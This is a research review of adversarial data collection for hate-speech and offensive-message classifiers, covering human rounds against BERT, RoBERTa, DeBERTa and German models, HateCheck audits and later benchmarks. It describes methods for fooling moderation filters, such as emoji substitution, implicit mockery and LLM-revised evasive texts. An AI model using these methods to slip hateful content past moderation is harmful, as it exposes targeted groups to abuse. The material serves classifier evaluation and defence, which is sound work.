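Dinan and colleagues started with a BERT model trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, the same kind of data in which Dixon and colleagues had found bias against identity terms. Workers had to write offensive messages that the model would label as safe. The instructions defined a message as offensive if it would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance, which covers much more than hate speech. Workers earned a point for each message that fooled the model, up to five points, and had two tries at each point. Once the workers had produced 1,000 successful messages, the researchers trained a new model on them together with the older data, and the next round began. From round 2 on, a message had to fool both the original model and the newest one.

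The average score fell from 4.56 points in round 1 to 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3 because the models got better, not because the later workers were worse at the game. Every message also went to the original model, which never changed. It passed 74% of the messages in round 1, 76% in round 2 and 83% in round 3, so the workers were as good as ever at fooling it. The newest model passed only 32% in round 2 and 19% in round 3.

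The researchers also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no model to fool. Of these, 18.2% contained a word from a list of common obscenities, compared with 2.6%, 1.5% and 1.2% in the three adversarial rounds. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the freely written messages and 9.8% of those from round 3. People who read 100 messages of each kind, without knowing which was which, found more figurative language in the adversarial ones (19% against 11%) and more that required knowledge of the world (14% against 8%). These differences arise partly because the original model was good at catching obscenities, and a message it caught could not enter the adversarial data.

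The table gives F1 for the offensive class. Each test set has about nine safe messages for every offensive one.

| Model | Wikipedia comments | Freely written messages | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained with the 3,000 free messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Retrained with all three adversarial rounds | 78.0 | 83.7 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |

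The zeros are by design, like BERT's on the first round of ANLI. The other two models were not targets in these rounds and trained on the same number of new messages, so the difference between them comes from the kind of message. Adversarial training helped most on round 3. It also made the filter flag Wikipedia comments more readily, which lowered precision from 85% to 71% and raised recall from 82% to 86%.

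After that, workers had to write replies to a snippet of friendly conversation, and their average score went back up to 2.89. The filter classified each reply without the conversation. In one example, a person says that they love to read, and the worker answers that reading the menu doesn't count. That reply is offensive only in context. On these replies, a new BERT model that also took the conversation as input reached an F1 of 66.4, compared with 59.0 without the conversation.

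The attackers in this project only tried to get unsafe messages past the filter, and nobody tried to write a harmless message that it would block. The safe messages came from an existing collection of small talk, so a model could do well on the safe part of the test just by recognising small talk.

### Annotators, labels and the first target

Vidgen and colleagues had annotators try to fool the model with both hateful posts that it would pass and harmless posts that it would flag. The first target was a RoBERTa model trained on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets of hateful and toxic text. The researchers hired 20 annotators, ten for twelve weeks and ten more for the last four, and gave them half a day of training, written guidelines and a meeting every working day. More than half of the annotators had been targets of online abuse. The annotators worked on Dynabench (Kiela, Bartolo and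 colleagues, 2021), a web platform for attacking live models. They entered each post with its correct label and, as in ANLI, saw the model's answer at once.

Between September 2020 and January 2021 they produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. From round 2 on, annotators also recorded the group each hateful entry attacked and its type: derogation (open insults and attacks), animosity (implicit or mocking abuse), dehumanization, threats, or support for hateful people, organisations or events.

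| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the ideas came from | Annotators' invention | A list of known difficulties | Real posts, altered | Real posts about an assigned group, altered |
| Entries | 11,157 | 9,996 | 9,950 | 10,152 |
| Share written as contrast sets | None | Half | Half | Half |
| Added to the target's training data | – | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
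| Error rate of the target model | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| on non-hateful entries | 64.6% | 38.9% | 20.5% | 23.7% |
| on hateful entries | 49.2% | 29.7% | 35.1% | 31.7% |

### From free invention to adapted posts

In round 1, annotators wrote whatever they thought would trick the classifier. About two thirds of the entries were hateful. Annotators sometimes repeated themselves or wrote the same sentence as a colleague. All the duplicates in the collection come from this round, according to the notes to the released data, *Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021).

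For round 2, the researchers listed 22 known difficulties, which they called pivots, with ten for hateful entries and twelve for non-hateful ones. The non-hateful pivots included quoting hate to object to it, using a colour word that can also name a group, swearing for emphasis, and insulting an object, an animal, an institution or an individual. The hateful pivots mostly involved indirect or unusual wording.

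Round 2 also introduced contrast sets, an idea from Matt Gardner and colleagues. After writing an entry, an annotator changed it as little as possible to flip the correct label, without seeing the model's predictions. A post that calls [group] a threat to the country might become one that says [group] are no threat to it, or one that calls the local council a threat. The two versions share nearly all their words, so a model that relies only on those shared words must misclassify one of them. When a group's name appears in both, it no longer predicts the label. Kiela and colleagues say the edits were also meant to keep the model from overfitting to a small pool of writers.

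Reviewing round 2, Vidgen and colleagues found many entries built on a template such as "[group] are [negative attribute]", with only the group changed. Annotators did this to cover many groups, and because a template that had fooled the model once would probably fool it again and improve their success rate. (Nie and colleagues had limited a similar incentive in ANLI by picking the target at random from several models.) But a model trained on dozens of copies can learn the pattern and label all of them correctly, so the copies add little to the training data and make the test data easier. Vidgen and colleagues banned templates from then on. They also told annotators to keep entries realistic, because some had strained to fit the pivot they were given.

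In rounds 3 and 4, annotators looked for real hateful posts online and based their entries on them, making at least one substantial change to each. In round 4, every annotator had a target group, read forums hostile to that group, and looked for harmless discussions of it that a classifier might flag. Real posts are often less blunt than invented ones. Animosity made up 15% of the hateful entries in round 2, 24% in round 3 and 29% in round 4.

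### How far the checkers agreed

Between three and five other annotators checked each original entry that had fooled the model, and one checked each contrast edit. Disputed cases went to an expert, 981 of them in round 3 and 967 in round 4. Vidgen and colleagues measured agreement on the original entries with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed among the checkers and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if they had handed out the same verdicts at random. Complete agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. When people use two labels equally often, $D_e$ is one half, so an alpha of 0.8 means that two checkers disagree on about 10% of entries, and an alpha of 0.5 means that they disagree on about 25%.

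Alpha was 0.815 in round 2, 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4. Vidgen and colleagues call the last two values moderate and compare them with 0.45 for a well-known dataset of personal attacks on Wikipedia. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard, requiring annotators to reach 0.7 in practice sessions before starting on a set of tweets.

The drop came as the entries became more realistic, and Vidgen and colleagues attribute it partly to the larger share of animosity, on which people often disagree. Because people frequently differed over the labels in rounds 3 and 4, not every model error in those rounds is a sign of brittleness. An expert settled the disputed cases, but a model that agreed with the overruled checker still counts as wrong.

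### New annotators lowered the scores

Ten people wrote all the round 2 data. The researchers first mixed every annotator's entries across the training and test sets, and models scored high. When they tested on entries from annotators kept out of the training set, scores fell substantially. They don't say by how much, but they used this stricter split for all their reported results.

They took the idea from *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), which does report the size of the effect. Geva and colleagues re-split three datasets so that no one who wrote training examples also wrote test examples. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, BERT's accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points compared with a random split of the same size. On MNLI, it rose for some groups of annotators and fell for others, by 4.6 points at most.

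Annotators missing from the training set may simply write harder examples. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved between 10% and 30% of a prolific annotator's examples from the test set to the training set. If the examples were only harder, training on a few of them should make little difference. On OpenBookQA and another set of questions, accuracy on the remaining examples rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, so the model had needed to learn that person's habits. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed. Geva and colleagues think the difference comes from the number of examples and how the work was divided among annotators. MNLI had 380 annotators, while a single person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. A hate-speech dataset written by 20 people is closer to OpenBookQA in how the work was divided, though it is much larger.

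### Which entries fooled the models

The first target model got more than half of the entries wrong. It did worse on the harmless entries than on the hateful ones, which fits the earlier findings about identity terms and profanity. (The paper's text attaches the round 1 and round 4 figures to the opposite labels. Its table must be right, because only the table's version averages to 54.7% in round 1 and agrees with the rates for the separate types of hate in round 4.)

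The models were more likely to catch an entry the more openly hateful it was. Of the types of hate, support for hateful entities fooled them most often, in 55.4% of cases over rounds 2 to 4, though it was rare, with only 61 entries in round 4. Animosity fooled them in 46.4% of cases, derogation in 28.3%, dehumanization in 24.8% and threats in 18.2%.

Between rounds 2 and 4, the error rate on non-hateful entries fell from 38.9% to 23.7%, while the rate on hateful entries rose from 29.7% to 31.7%. The growing share of animosity among hateful entries accounts for the rise. If round 4 had contained the same mix of types as round 2, its error rate on hateful entries would have been about 29%. Annotators may also have been writing harder entries within each type by round 4.

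These error rates are not directly comparable with those for ANLI, because the annotators here were trained, could choose either label, and worked with two labels instead of three. The rates also include the contrast edits, since the paper's overall figure of 36.6% is the average over all 41,255 entries. So the error rate fell from 54.7% in a round where annotators saw the model's answer to every entry to 34.3% in one where they wrote half of the entries without seeing it. Kiela and colleagues give a validated error rate of 43.90% for a collection of the same size, and neither paper explains the difference.

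### Better models and harder tests at once

Vidgen and colleagues set aside a test set from each round and tested all four target models on each. Unlike ANLI's test sets, these include entries that failed to fool the model, so a target's score on its own round is not forced towards zero. That score is close to what the error rate would suggest. The scores are macro F1, averaged over five training runs. The last four models in the table were trained on the entries of a single round and none of the public data.

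| Model | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First target | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Second target | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Third target | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Fourth target | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Round 1 entries only | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 entries only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Round 3 entries only | 72.7 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 73.2 |
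| Round 4 entries only | 72.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 |

The error rate fell over the rounds, yet Vidgen and colleagues also say that the data became harder. Both can be true because each new round changes the model and the entries together. Let $F(m, r)$ be the score of target model $m$ on the test set of round $r$. The change from one round to the next splits into two parts:

$$F(k{+}1, k{+}1) - F(k, k) = \big[F(k{+}1, k{+}1) - F(k, k{+}1)\big] + \big[F(k, k{+}1) - F(k, k)\big]$$

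The first bracket compares the new model with the old one on the same entries. The second compares the old model's score on the new entries with its score on the entries written to trick it.

| Step | Total change | From the new model | From the new entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 to 2 | +21.2 | +11.6 | +9.6 |
| Round 2 to 3 | +10.9 | +14.1 | −3.2 |
| Round 3 to 4 | −1.0 | +1.1 | −2.1 |

Between rounds 2 and 3, the entries became about three points harder for the existing model, but the new model was 14 points better, so the error rate fell. Between rounds 3 and 4, both effects were small, about the size of the variation between training runs, and the error rate stayed the same.

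How hard a round is depends on the model being tested. The first target scored higher on every later test set than on round 1, because annotators had written round 1 to fool it. The fourth target's score of 92.0 on round 1 is due in large part to its training on the rest of that round. Some of the single-round models support the claim that later rounds are harder. The model trained on round 2 and the model trained on round 4 both scored lowest on round 4, even though the round 4 model should have had an advantage there.

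The rounds were not equally useful for training. Adding round 1 to the training data raised the score on the round 1 test from 44.8 for the first target to 90.2 for the second, but the second did no better than the first on rounds 3 and 4. A model trained only on round 1 scored below 50 on round 3, while one trained only on round 2, which has fewer than 10,000 entries, scored 77.4 on round 3 and 74.9 on round 4. The third target, trained on the same entries plus round 1 and the 468,928 public ones, did no better on either. It had worked best with the round 2 entries repeated a hundred times in its training data. Round 1 had neither pivots nor contrast sets and round 2 had both, so these scores can't separate their effects.

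### HateCheck and the effect of contrast sets

Vidgen and colleagues also tested their target models on HateCheck, which their own annotators had not written. It consists of 3,728 short posts, about 69% of them hateful, that check 29 specific abilities of a classifier. The first target model labelled 60% of the posts correctly, and the fourth labelled 95% correctly. The best of the four models tested in the HateCheck paper got 77%.

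The second target was right on 91% of the hateful posts but only 67% of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy works out at about 84%, up from 60% for the first target, but that score alone is not enough here because accuracy on harmless posts fell. Since the first target scored above 67% on harmless posts but only 60% overall, it must have missed over 40% of the hateful ones. The second model had apparently learned to call more posts hateful, perhaps because two thirds of the round 1 entries were. The fourth target scored 95% on hateful posts and 93% on harmless ones.

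Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck is not fully independent of their data. The round 2 pivots cover many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests, such as quoted hate and insults aimed at objects. The researchers found no exact copies of HateCheck entries in their data, and only 21 matches after ignoring capitals and punctuation, about 0.05% of the dataset. Copied text is therefore not the problem, but a model trained on the same kinds of difficulty will naturally do well on the test. They also note that a good score shows only that a model lacks the particular weaknesses HateCheck tests.

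A later experiment shows how much of the gain could come from the contrast sets. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, trained one BERT model on the original entries alone and another on about half originals and half contrast edits. They tested both models on HateCheck and on 1,490 real tweets that mention a group, taken from an earlier dataset about hate against immigrants and women.

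| Test | Training data | Macro F1 | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Originals only | 67 | 24% | 35% |
| HateCheck | With contrast sets | 88 | 8% | 13% |
| Real tweets | Originals only | 60 | 36% | 44% |
| Real tweets | With contrast sets | 65 | 43% | 24% |

The contrast sets added 21 points on HateCheck and 5 on the tweets. HateCheck's harmless posts are mostly close counterparts of hateful ones, so training on contrast pairs suits it especially well. On the tweets, the model caught much more hate but also flagged more harmless posts, an error that contrast sets might have been expected to reduce. Sen and colleagues attribute these extra false alarms to the kind of edit used. Models trained only on edits to identity words flagged the most harmless posts, and mixing in other edits, such as added negations, reduced the problem.

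### The same models on posts by real users

In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) retested the models from all four rounds on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Averaged over the years, the models' macro F1 scores were 59.8, 55.3, 56.4 and 59.2, in round order. They showed no improvement like the rise from 60% to 95% on HateCheck. The posts come from a collection of online attacks in Singapore, whose labels may not match the definition the models had learned. A mismatch could lower all four scores, but it would not obviously hide a large improvement from the first model to the last.

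In a second test, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced a word in each of about 340 sentences with a newly coined word of the same meaning, which should leave the label unchanged. The first model changed its answer for 12 sentences (3.5%) and the fourth for 22 (6.5%). These counts are too small to show that adversarial training made the model worse, but again there is no sign that it helped.

Other hate-speech detectors also score much lower on everyday traffic than on test posts. Tonneau and colleagues had people label 240,000 tweets, randomly sampled from all those posted on a single day in 2022. On average, only 0.7% were hateful. They measured public detectors by average precision, which is high when a model ranks hateful posts above the rest. The detectors averaged 87.2% on HateCheck and 9.4% on the day's tweets. Much of the difference comes from the rarity of hate, since a random ranking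 would already get about 70% on HateCheck and under 1% on the tweets. But moderators have to find hate where it is rare, and many of the posts that the detectors ranked highest were merely offensive.

Researchers still use a RoBERTa model from the project as a baseline. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran it on four outside datasets and got F1 scores of 66.7, 72.4, 79.4 and 82.3, an average of 75.2. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta with about sixty times as many parameters, averaged 74.1 on the same four.

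## Emoji and German: the hate-speech protocol repeated and revised

In the last of the four English rounds, annotators fooled the model about half as often as in the first. Two later projects show how far that result carries over. One attacked the retrained model with emoji, and the other applied the method to German and changed how annotators found their examples.

### Why emoji defeated models trained on text

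*Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) studied hateful posts in which an emoji carries part of the meaning. The starting model was DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, trained on the public datasets and all four rounds of entries that Vidgen and colleagues had used. It correctly labelled 82.8% of the test entries from those rounds, but only 58.5% of new entries with emoji, where guessing would give about 50%.

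Part of the problem is how models process emoji. By default, BERT converts every emoji to the same "unknown" token, so two posts that differ only in whether [group] appears with a heart or a weapon emoji become the same input and get the same label. DeBERTa has distinct representations for different emoji, but its pretraining data probably contained few of them, and hate-speech datasets add little. In one collection of 24,783 tweets, 5.8% are hateful, and only 7.4% of those, about a hundred tweets, contain emoji. Kirk and colleagues also tested BERTweet, which was pretrained on tweets and replaces each emoji with its name in words. DeBERTa did better in every round, so replacing emoji with words does not seem to be enough, although the two models differ in other ways too.

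The other part is the old reliance on group names. To measure it, Kirk and colleagues studied 3,295 real tweets and then wrote HatemojiCheck, a set of 3,930 short test posts about six groups. It has 2,126 posts that use emoji in one of seven ways and 1,804 variants that change the target, reverse the sentiment or remove the emoji. The starting model correctly classified 93.4% of the variants without emoji, but only 71.7% of the emoji originals.

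Perspective, a moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit, shows the pattern most clearly. It caught 14% of the hateful posts when an emoji replaced the group's name, compared with 98% when the name was written out. When the post named the group and an emoji replaced a threatening verb, it caught 94%, but it also flagged 80% of the posts in which the wording was supportive instead. It seems to have reacted to the group's name and largely ignored the emoji. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial services, found that they still flagged too much when identity words were present and missed hate when those words were absent.

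### Three more rounds

Ten trained annotators attacked the model on Dynabench for three weeks in 2021, with a new target each week. Every entry had to contain an emoji. Two other people checked each entry, and its writer then made a contrast edit by changing either the emoji or a little of the text. The resulting dataset, HatemojiBuild, has 5,912 entries. Contrast edits make up half of the dataset, and half of all entries are hateful.

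In the first week, over 60% of the original entries fooled the model, 35 points more than in the last text round and also more than in the first text round. After retraining, the rate fell by 24 points in the second week and by only one more point in the third. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Emoji entries from the three rounds | HatemojiCheck | Text entries from the four earlier rounds |
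|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on the 24,783 tweets | 48.9 | 57.8 | 58.9 |
| Perspective | 50.8 | 68.9 | 67.9 |
| Starting model | 58.5 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| After one emoji round | 75.7 | 87.9 | 82.3 |
| After two | 75.9 | 86.7 | 82.4 |
| After three | 74.4 | 87.1 | 82.7 |

Earlier adversarial training on text had helped a little with emoji, since the starting model beat both Perspective and BERT, but most of the robustness had to come from new examples. Only 1,595 training entries, all from the first round, account for the whole improvement, and they worked best when repeated a hundred times. The last three models are too close to rank because each comes from a single training run and the standard error on 593 emoji entries is about 1.8 points.

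The plateau may reflect a change in what the annotators wrote. In the first week they often replaced a group's name with an emoji, a trick that a model can learn from a few hundred cases. By the third week they had turned to irony and mockery. Animosity, the implicit kind of abuse, rose from 7% to 28% of the hateful entries. It was also among the hardest kinds for the earlier models to catch in plain text, so emoji were probably not the main difficulty that remained after the first round.

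The ten-point gain on HatemojiCheck is better evidence than the larger gain on the annotators' own entries, because the lead author wrote HatemojiCheck before the attacks began and different people checked it. Perspective scored 68.9% on HatemojiCheck, about what a program would get by calling every post hateful (67.5%). The comparison favours the retrained models, though, because they had been trained on emoji.

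After one or two emoji rounds, the models still flagged more than half of the neutral statements of the form "My new manager is [group]". The same models scored above 95% on HateCheck, which also includes neutral statements about groups, so doing well on one set of such statements evidently does not guarantee doing well on another.

### Four ways of finding German examples

Kirk and colleagues warn that annotators run out of ideas and start producing unrealistic or simplistic examples. In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) tried to prevent this by giving annotators a different kind of help in each round after the first. Their dataset, GAHD, contains 10,996 German examples, 42.4% of them hateful.

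The target was gelectra-large, a German model similar to BERT. It started from about 5,200 labelled posts and comments, roughly 1% of what the English project had. Seven annotators, all students or university staff, worked 30 hours each in 2023, and two more joined for round 4.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Write freely | Check translated English entries that fooled the model | Check news sentences that the model flagged | Edit difficult entries to flip the label |
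| Examples | 2,175 | 4,134 | 3,227 | 1,460 |
| Hateful | 46.0% | 73.6% | 1.5% | 39.4% |
| Direct submissions that fooled the model | 41.3% | 34.5% | – | 31.3% |
| Other examples that fooled it | – | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 37.8% |

Round 1 repeated the English method and showed that the definition of hate speech needed adapting as well as the language. For example, annotators disagreed about whether French or American migrants count as a protected group. The researchers decided that only migrant groups with a history of marginalization in German-speaking countries count, and relabelled the round. Annotators also disagreed about text that quotes hate without showing the writer's own view, and about threats against nobody in particular.

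For round 2, the researchers ran the English entries of Vidgen and colleagues through Google Translate and kept those on which the German model disagreed with the English label. Annotators then checked whether each translation still made sense and its label still applied in a German-speaking setting. This yielded 3,996 examples. Annotators could also submit their own entries inspired by the translations, and they added 138.

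Round 3 started with a million sentences from German newspapers. Newspapers seldom print hate speech, so a sentence the model flags is probably a false alarm. The model flagged 8,056 sentences, and annotators reviewed 3,227 of them, starting with those the model was most confident about. Only 48 ended up labeled hateful.

In round 4, each annotator received about 300 earlier entries that the model had got wrong or had been unsure about, and tried to edit each entry so that its label flipped. They also submitted 160 new entries directly.

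### Why nearly 100% is not a high error rate

The rate for freely written entries counts every attempt, including failed ones. In rounds 2 and 3, the researchers first removed the failed candidates, as Nie and colleagues did for ANLI's test sets, so the rate would be near 100% for any model that makes any mistakes.

The model flagged 0.8% of the million news sentences. Annotators checked 3,227 of these and found that the model was wrong about 98.5%; the other 48 were hateful. A much better model that flagged only fifty harmless sentences in a million would also be wrong about nearly 100% of the sentences it flagged. The 0.8% is not comparable with the 41.3% of round 1 either, because the journalists were not trying to fool the model.

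The rates for direct submissions can be compared, but with some care, because rounds 2 and 4 had only 138 and 160 entries, giving each rate a standard error of about four points. The model probably did become harder to fool after round 1, but the difference between 34.5% and 31.3% could easily be due to chance.

### What training on GAHD changed

Training on all four rounds raised the model's macro F1 on the GAHD test set from 62.3 to 82.2. The gain on the German version of HateCheck was about as large.

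The GAHD figure needs some discounting. The researchers kept two thirds of the dataset's items because a version of this same model had misclassified them, which lowers the starting score, as it did for the target models in ANLI. An item's source also helps predict its label, since news sentences are nearly always harmless and translations are mostly hateful. Goldzycher and colleagues split each round at random between training and test data, so both contain these patterns. Giving every item the more common label in its round would yield about 75% accuracy and a macro F1 of about 74. The model's input doesn't include the round number, but the model may well be able to identify newspaper prose. HateCheck has neither problem, so the gain on it is more reliable.

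Goldzycher and colleagues compared the kinds of support by adding just 800 examples at a time to the original training data. The table shows percentage accuracy on German HateCheck overall and on two of its categories.

| Added to the training data | All of HateCheck | Neutral statements about a group | Implicit derogation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.8 | 35.7 | 74.5 |
| 800 from round 1 (free writing) | 79.6 | 82.1 | 71.1 |
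| 800 from round 2 (translations) | 78.0 | 4.3 | 97.9 |
| 800 from round 3 (news) | 74.7 | 80.7 | 43.5 |
| 800 from round 4 (edits) | 78.1 | 93.6 | 44.2 |
| 800 from all rounds | 86.6 | 90.7 | 77.9 |
| All 7,701 training examples | 89.0 | 94.3 | 90.4 |

Training on a single round pushed the model towards one label in most cases. Trained on the translations, which are mostly hateful, it caught almost all the implicit abuse but also flagged nearly every harmless sentence that named a group. Training on the news sentences had the opposite effect. Mixing the rounds avoided both biases, and 800 mixed examples gave four fifths of the gain from the full training set.

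Label balance doesn't seem to explain that, because round 1 was about as balanced as the mixture (46% hateful against 42%) but gained only 2.8 points, while the mixture gained 9.8. Variety in how people found the examples probably helps. The direct evidence on variety is weaker. Goldzycher and colleagues used software to sort GAHD into 22 topics, including COVID-19, the war in Ukraine and football. *Building a Benchmark Dataset for Robust German Hate Speech Detection* (Schneider and Goldzycher, 2024), the project's final report, found only eight topics in a similar analysis and left over 7,000 entries unsorted. The topic count varies too much between the two analyses to be a good measure of diversity, and neither analysis compares supported rounds with free writing.

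Schneider and Goldzycher conclude that a handwritten example improves the model more than one that an annotator has only checked, but that checking is faster, which can offset or outweigh that advantage. If the two late recruits worked no longer than the others, the project produced at least 40 examples per annotator hour. Most of the examples came from the two rounds of checking. However, a filter can only find errors in text that already exists.

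The retrained model scored slightly lower on the original German datasets. Schneider and Goldzycher find this unsurprising, because those test sets have the sampling biases that adversarial data is supposed to counteract. They add that neither the original nor the adversarial data represents the posts a deployed system receives.

### Commercial services and language models on GAHD

Goldzycher and colleagues also ran two moderation services and several large language models of the time on the GAHD test set. LeoLM is Meta's Llama 2 with further training on German. The scores are macro F1, and "five examples" means the prompt included five labelled posts.

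| System | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 61.0 | – |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 69.5 | – |
| LeoLM 7B | 30.5 | 46.3 |
| LeoLM 70B | 59.1 | 76.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.0 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4 | 80.9 | 83.3 |
| gelectra-large, retrained on GAHD | 82.2 | – |

The retrained model has 335 million parameters and came within about a point of GPT-4, though it had the advantage of training on thousands of examples from the same collection. Both services got the same 315 entries wrong, mostly hateful ones from the translated round. Every language model got the same 30 entries wrong, with or without examples. All 30 were harmless, and many were replies to hate or reports of hate crimes.

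Researchers still use GAHD as a German test set, for instance in *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025). In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026), the best of six training conditions gave a macro F1 of 61.3 for Llama 3.2 1B and 77.7 for Qwen2.5 14B. Both scores are below that of the much smaller gelectra model, but the comparison is rough, partly because the 2026 paper set the cutoff for calling a post hateful at the average predicted probability instead of 0.5.

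### Collections since 2025

No data collection from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the full protocol, in which people attack a hate-speech model over several rounds of retraining. New work in other languages uses different methods. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) provides functional tests for low-resource languages of Southeast Asia, and *Lost in Localization* (2025) automates the attacks.

RabakBench is a safety benchmark for the languages of Singapore. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote and repeatedly revised texts to make five moderation classifiers miss harmful content or flag harmless content. A human reviewer then removed texts that were nonsensical or did not fit local usage. This process is similar to GAHD's second round, except that language models wrote the candidate texts, whereas GAHD used translated entries. Only successful attacks entered this part of the benchmark, so the five classifiers'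 scores on it have the same problem as GAHD's near-100% rates.

Someone also has to check that the altered post in a successful attack is still hateful. *HateBench* (2025), which tests detectors on machine-written hate speech, had annotators read 30 samples for each automated attack. For every attack except one that paraphrased the whole text, between 71.4% and 100% of the altered posts were still hateful, so for some methods more than a quarter of the apparent successes may not have been detector errors.

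## HateCheck and audits of commercial moderation services

The English, emoji and German projects all used HateCheck as an external test of their retrained models. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built HateCheck from 29 functional tests, each a group of short cases that test one ability. They ran it on two commercial moderation services and two BERT models.

### Building the tests

Röttger and colleagues started with a list of 59 abilities that a hate-speech classifier might need. They drew it from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs, most of which monitor and report online hate. The most common concern was that moderation systems flag people who quote hate to condemn it.

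To keep the labels clear, the researchers left out anything that depends on context beyond a single text and anything whose hatefulness people dispute, such as jokes. Of the 29 remaining tests, 18 contain hateful posts, including threats, dehumanizing insults and hate phrased as a question. The other 11 contain harmless posts, which the researchers wrote by changing hateful ones as little as possible.

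One of the tests of harmless content covers negated hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die", which shares most of its words with a threat. Another covers counter-speech, in which the writer quotes an insult against [group] and calls it hurtful. A third covers reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves. The researchers asked people they knew from these groups, who said the reclaimed uses were realistic.

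Most cases come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators labelled each of the 3,901 cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. Röttger and colleagues removed these cases and all others from the same templates, leaving 3,728, of which 2,563 are hateful. Because agreement was so high, disputed labels can't explain many of the errors below, though they might in the later rounds of the English project. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages but left out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

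### Catching the hate and failing the contrasts

The two BERT models were fine-tuned on separate collections of 24,783 and 99,996 tweets, of which 5.8% and 5.0% were hateful. The commercial services were Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. HateCheck tested Perspective in December 2020, using a 50% cutoff on its "identity attack" score, and SiftNinja a month later. The table gives percentage accuracy.

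| Cases | BERT (24,783 tweets) | BERT (99,996 tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| All cases | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |
| Threats phrased as general statements | 91.4 | 83.6 | 100.0 | 2.1 |
| Negated hate | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Dehumanizing insults | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 | 10.0 |
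| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Hateful slurs | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Neutral statements about a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Positive statements about a group | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |

The BERT models had scored 91.5% and 92.9% on held-out tweets from their own collections, so accuracy fell by about 30 points on HateCheck. But accuracy is a poor measure on both tests, because a program that called every tweet harmless would have scored 94% or 95% on the tweets, and one that called everything hateful would score 68.8% on HateCheck, better than either BERT model.

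Macro F1 on the held-out tweets was only 70.8 for the first model and 70.3 for the second. Together, the first model's F1 and accuracy imply that it found about 63% of the hateful tweets in its own test set, and that only a little over a third of the tweets it flagged were hateful. Its high accuracy had hidden how weak it already was in-distribution. HateCheck also shows which kinds of post it gets wrong.

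The rows for threats and negated hate show the clearest sign of reliance on keywords. A model that ignored the word "no" would give a threat and its negation the same label, and would be right about exactly one of them. Its accuracies on the two tests would then add up to 100%, whether it flagged everything or nothing, compared with 200% for a perfect model. The four systems' sums are 104%, 96%, 104% and 98%, all close to what a model that ignored negation would get, though this is a rough check because the two tests are not exact pairs. SiftNinja's 96.2% on negated hate doesn't show that it handles negation, since it also flagged hardly any threats.

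The results for reclaimed slurs also depended more on the word than on how it was used. SiftNinja correctly classified every case containing one of the five slurs and misclassified every case containing any of the other four.

The BERT models and Perspective did well on both hateful and harmless posts containing profanity. Röttger and colleagues conclude that these models can distinguish different uses of some swear words. That conclusion may be too generous, because the harmless examples in the paper, such as swearing about a bad day, don't mention any group. A model could pass by detecting a group's name and ignoring how the writer swears.

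Group names alone can't explain these false positives, however, because Perspective flagged 46% of positive statements about a group, such as "I love [group]", but only 16% of neutral ones, such as "I live with two [group]". It may have been flagging group names combined with strong feeling of any kind.

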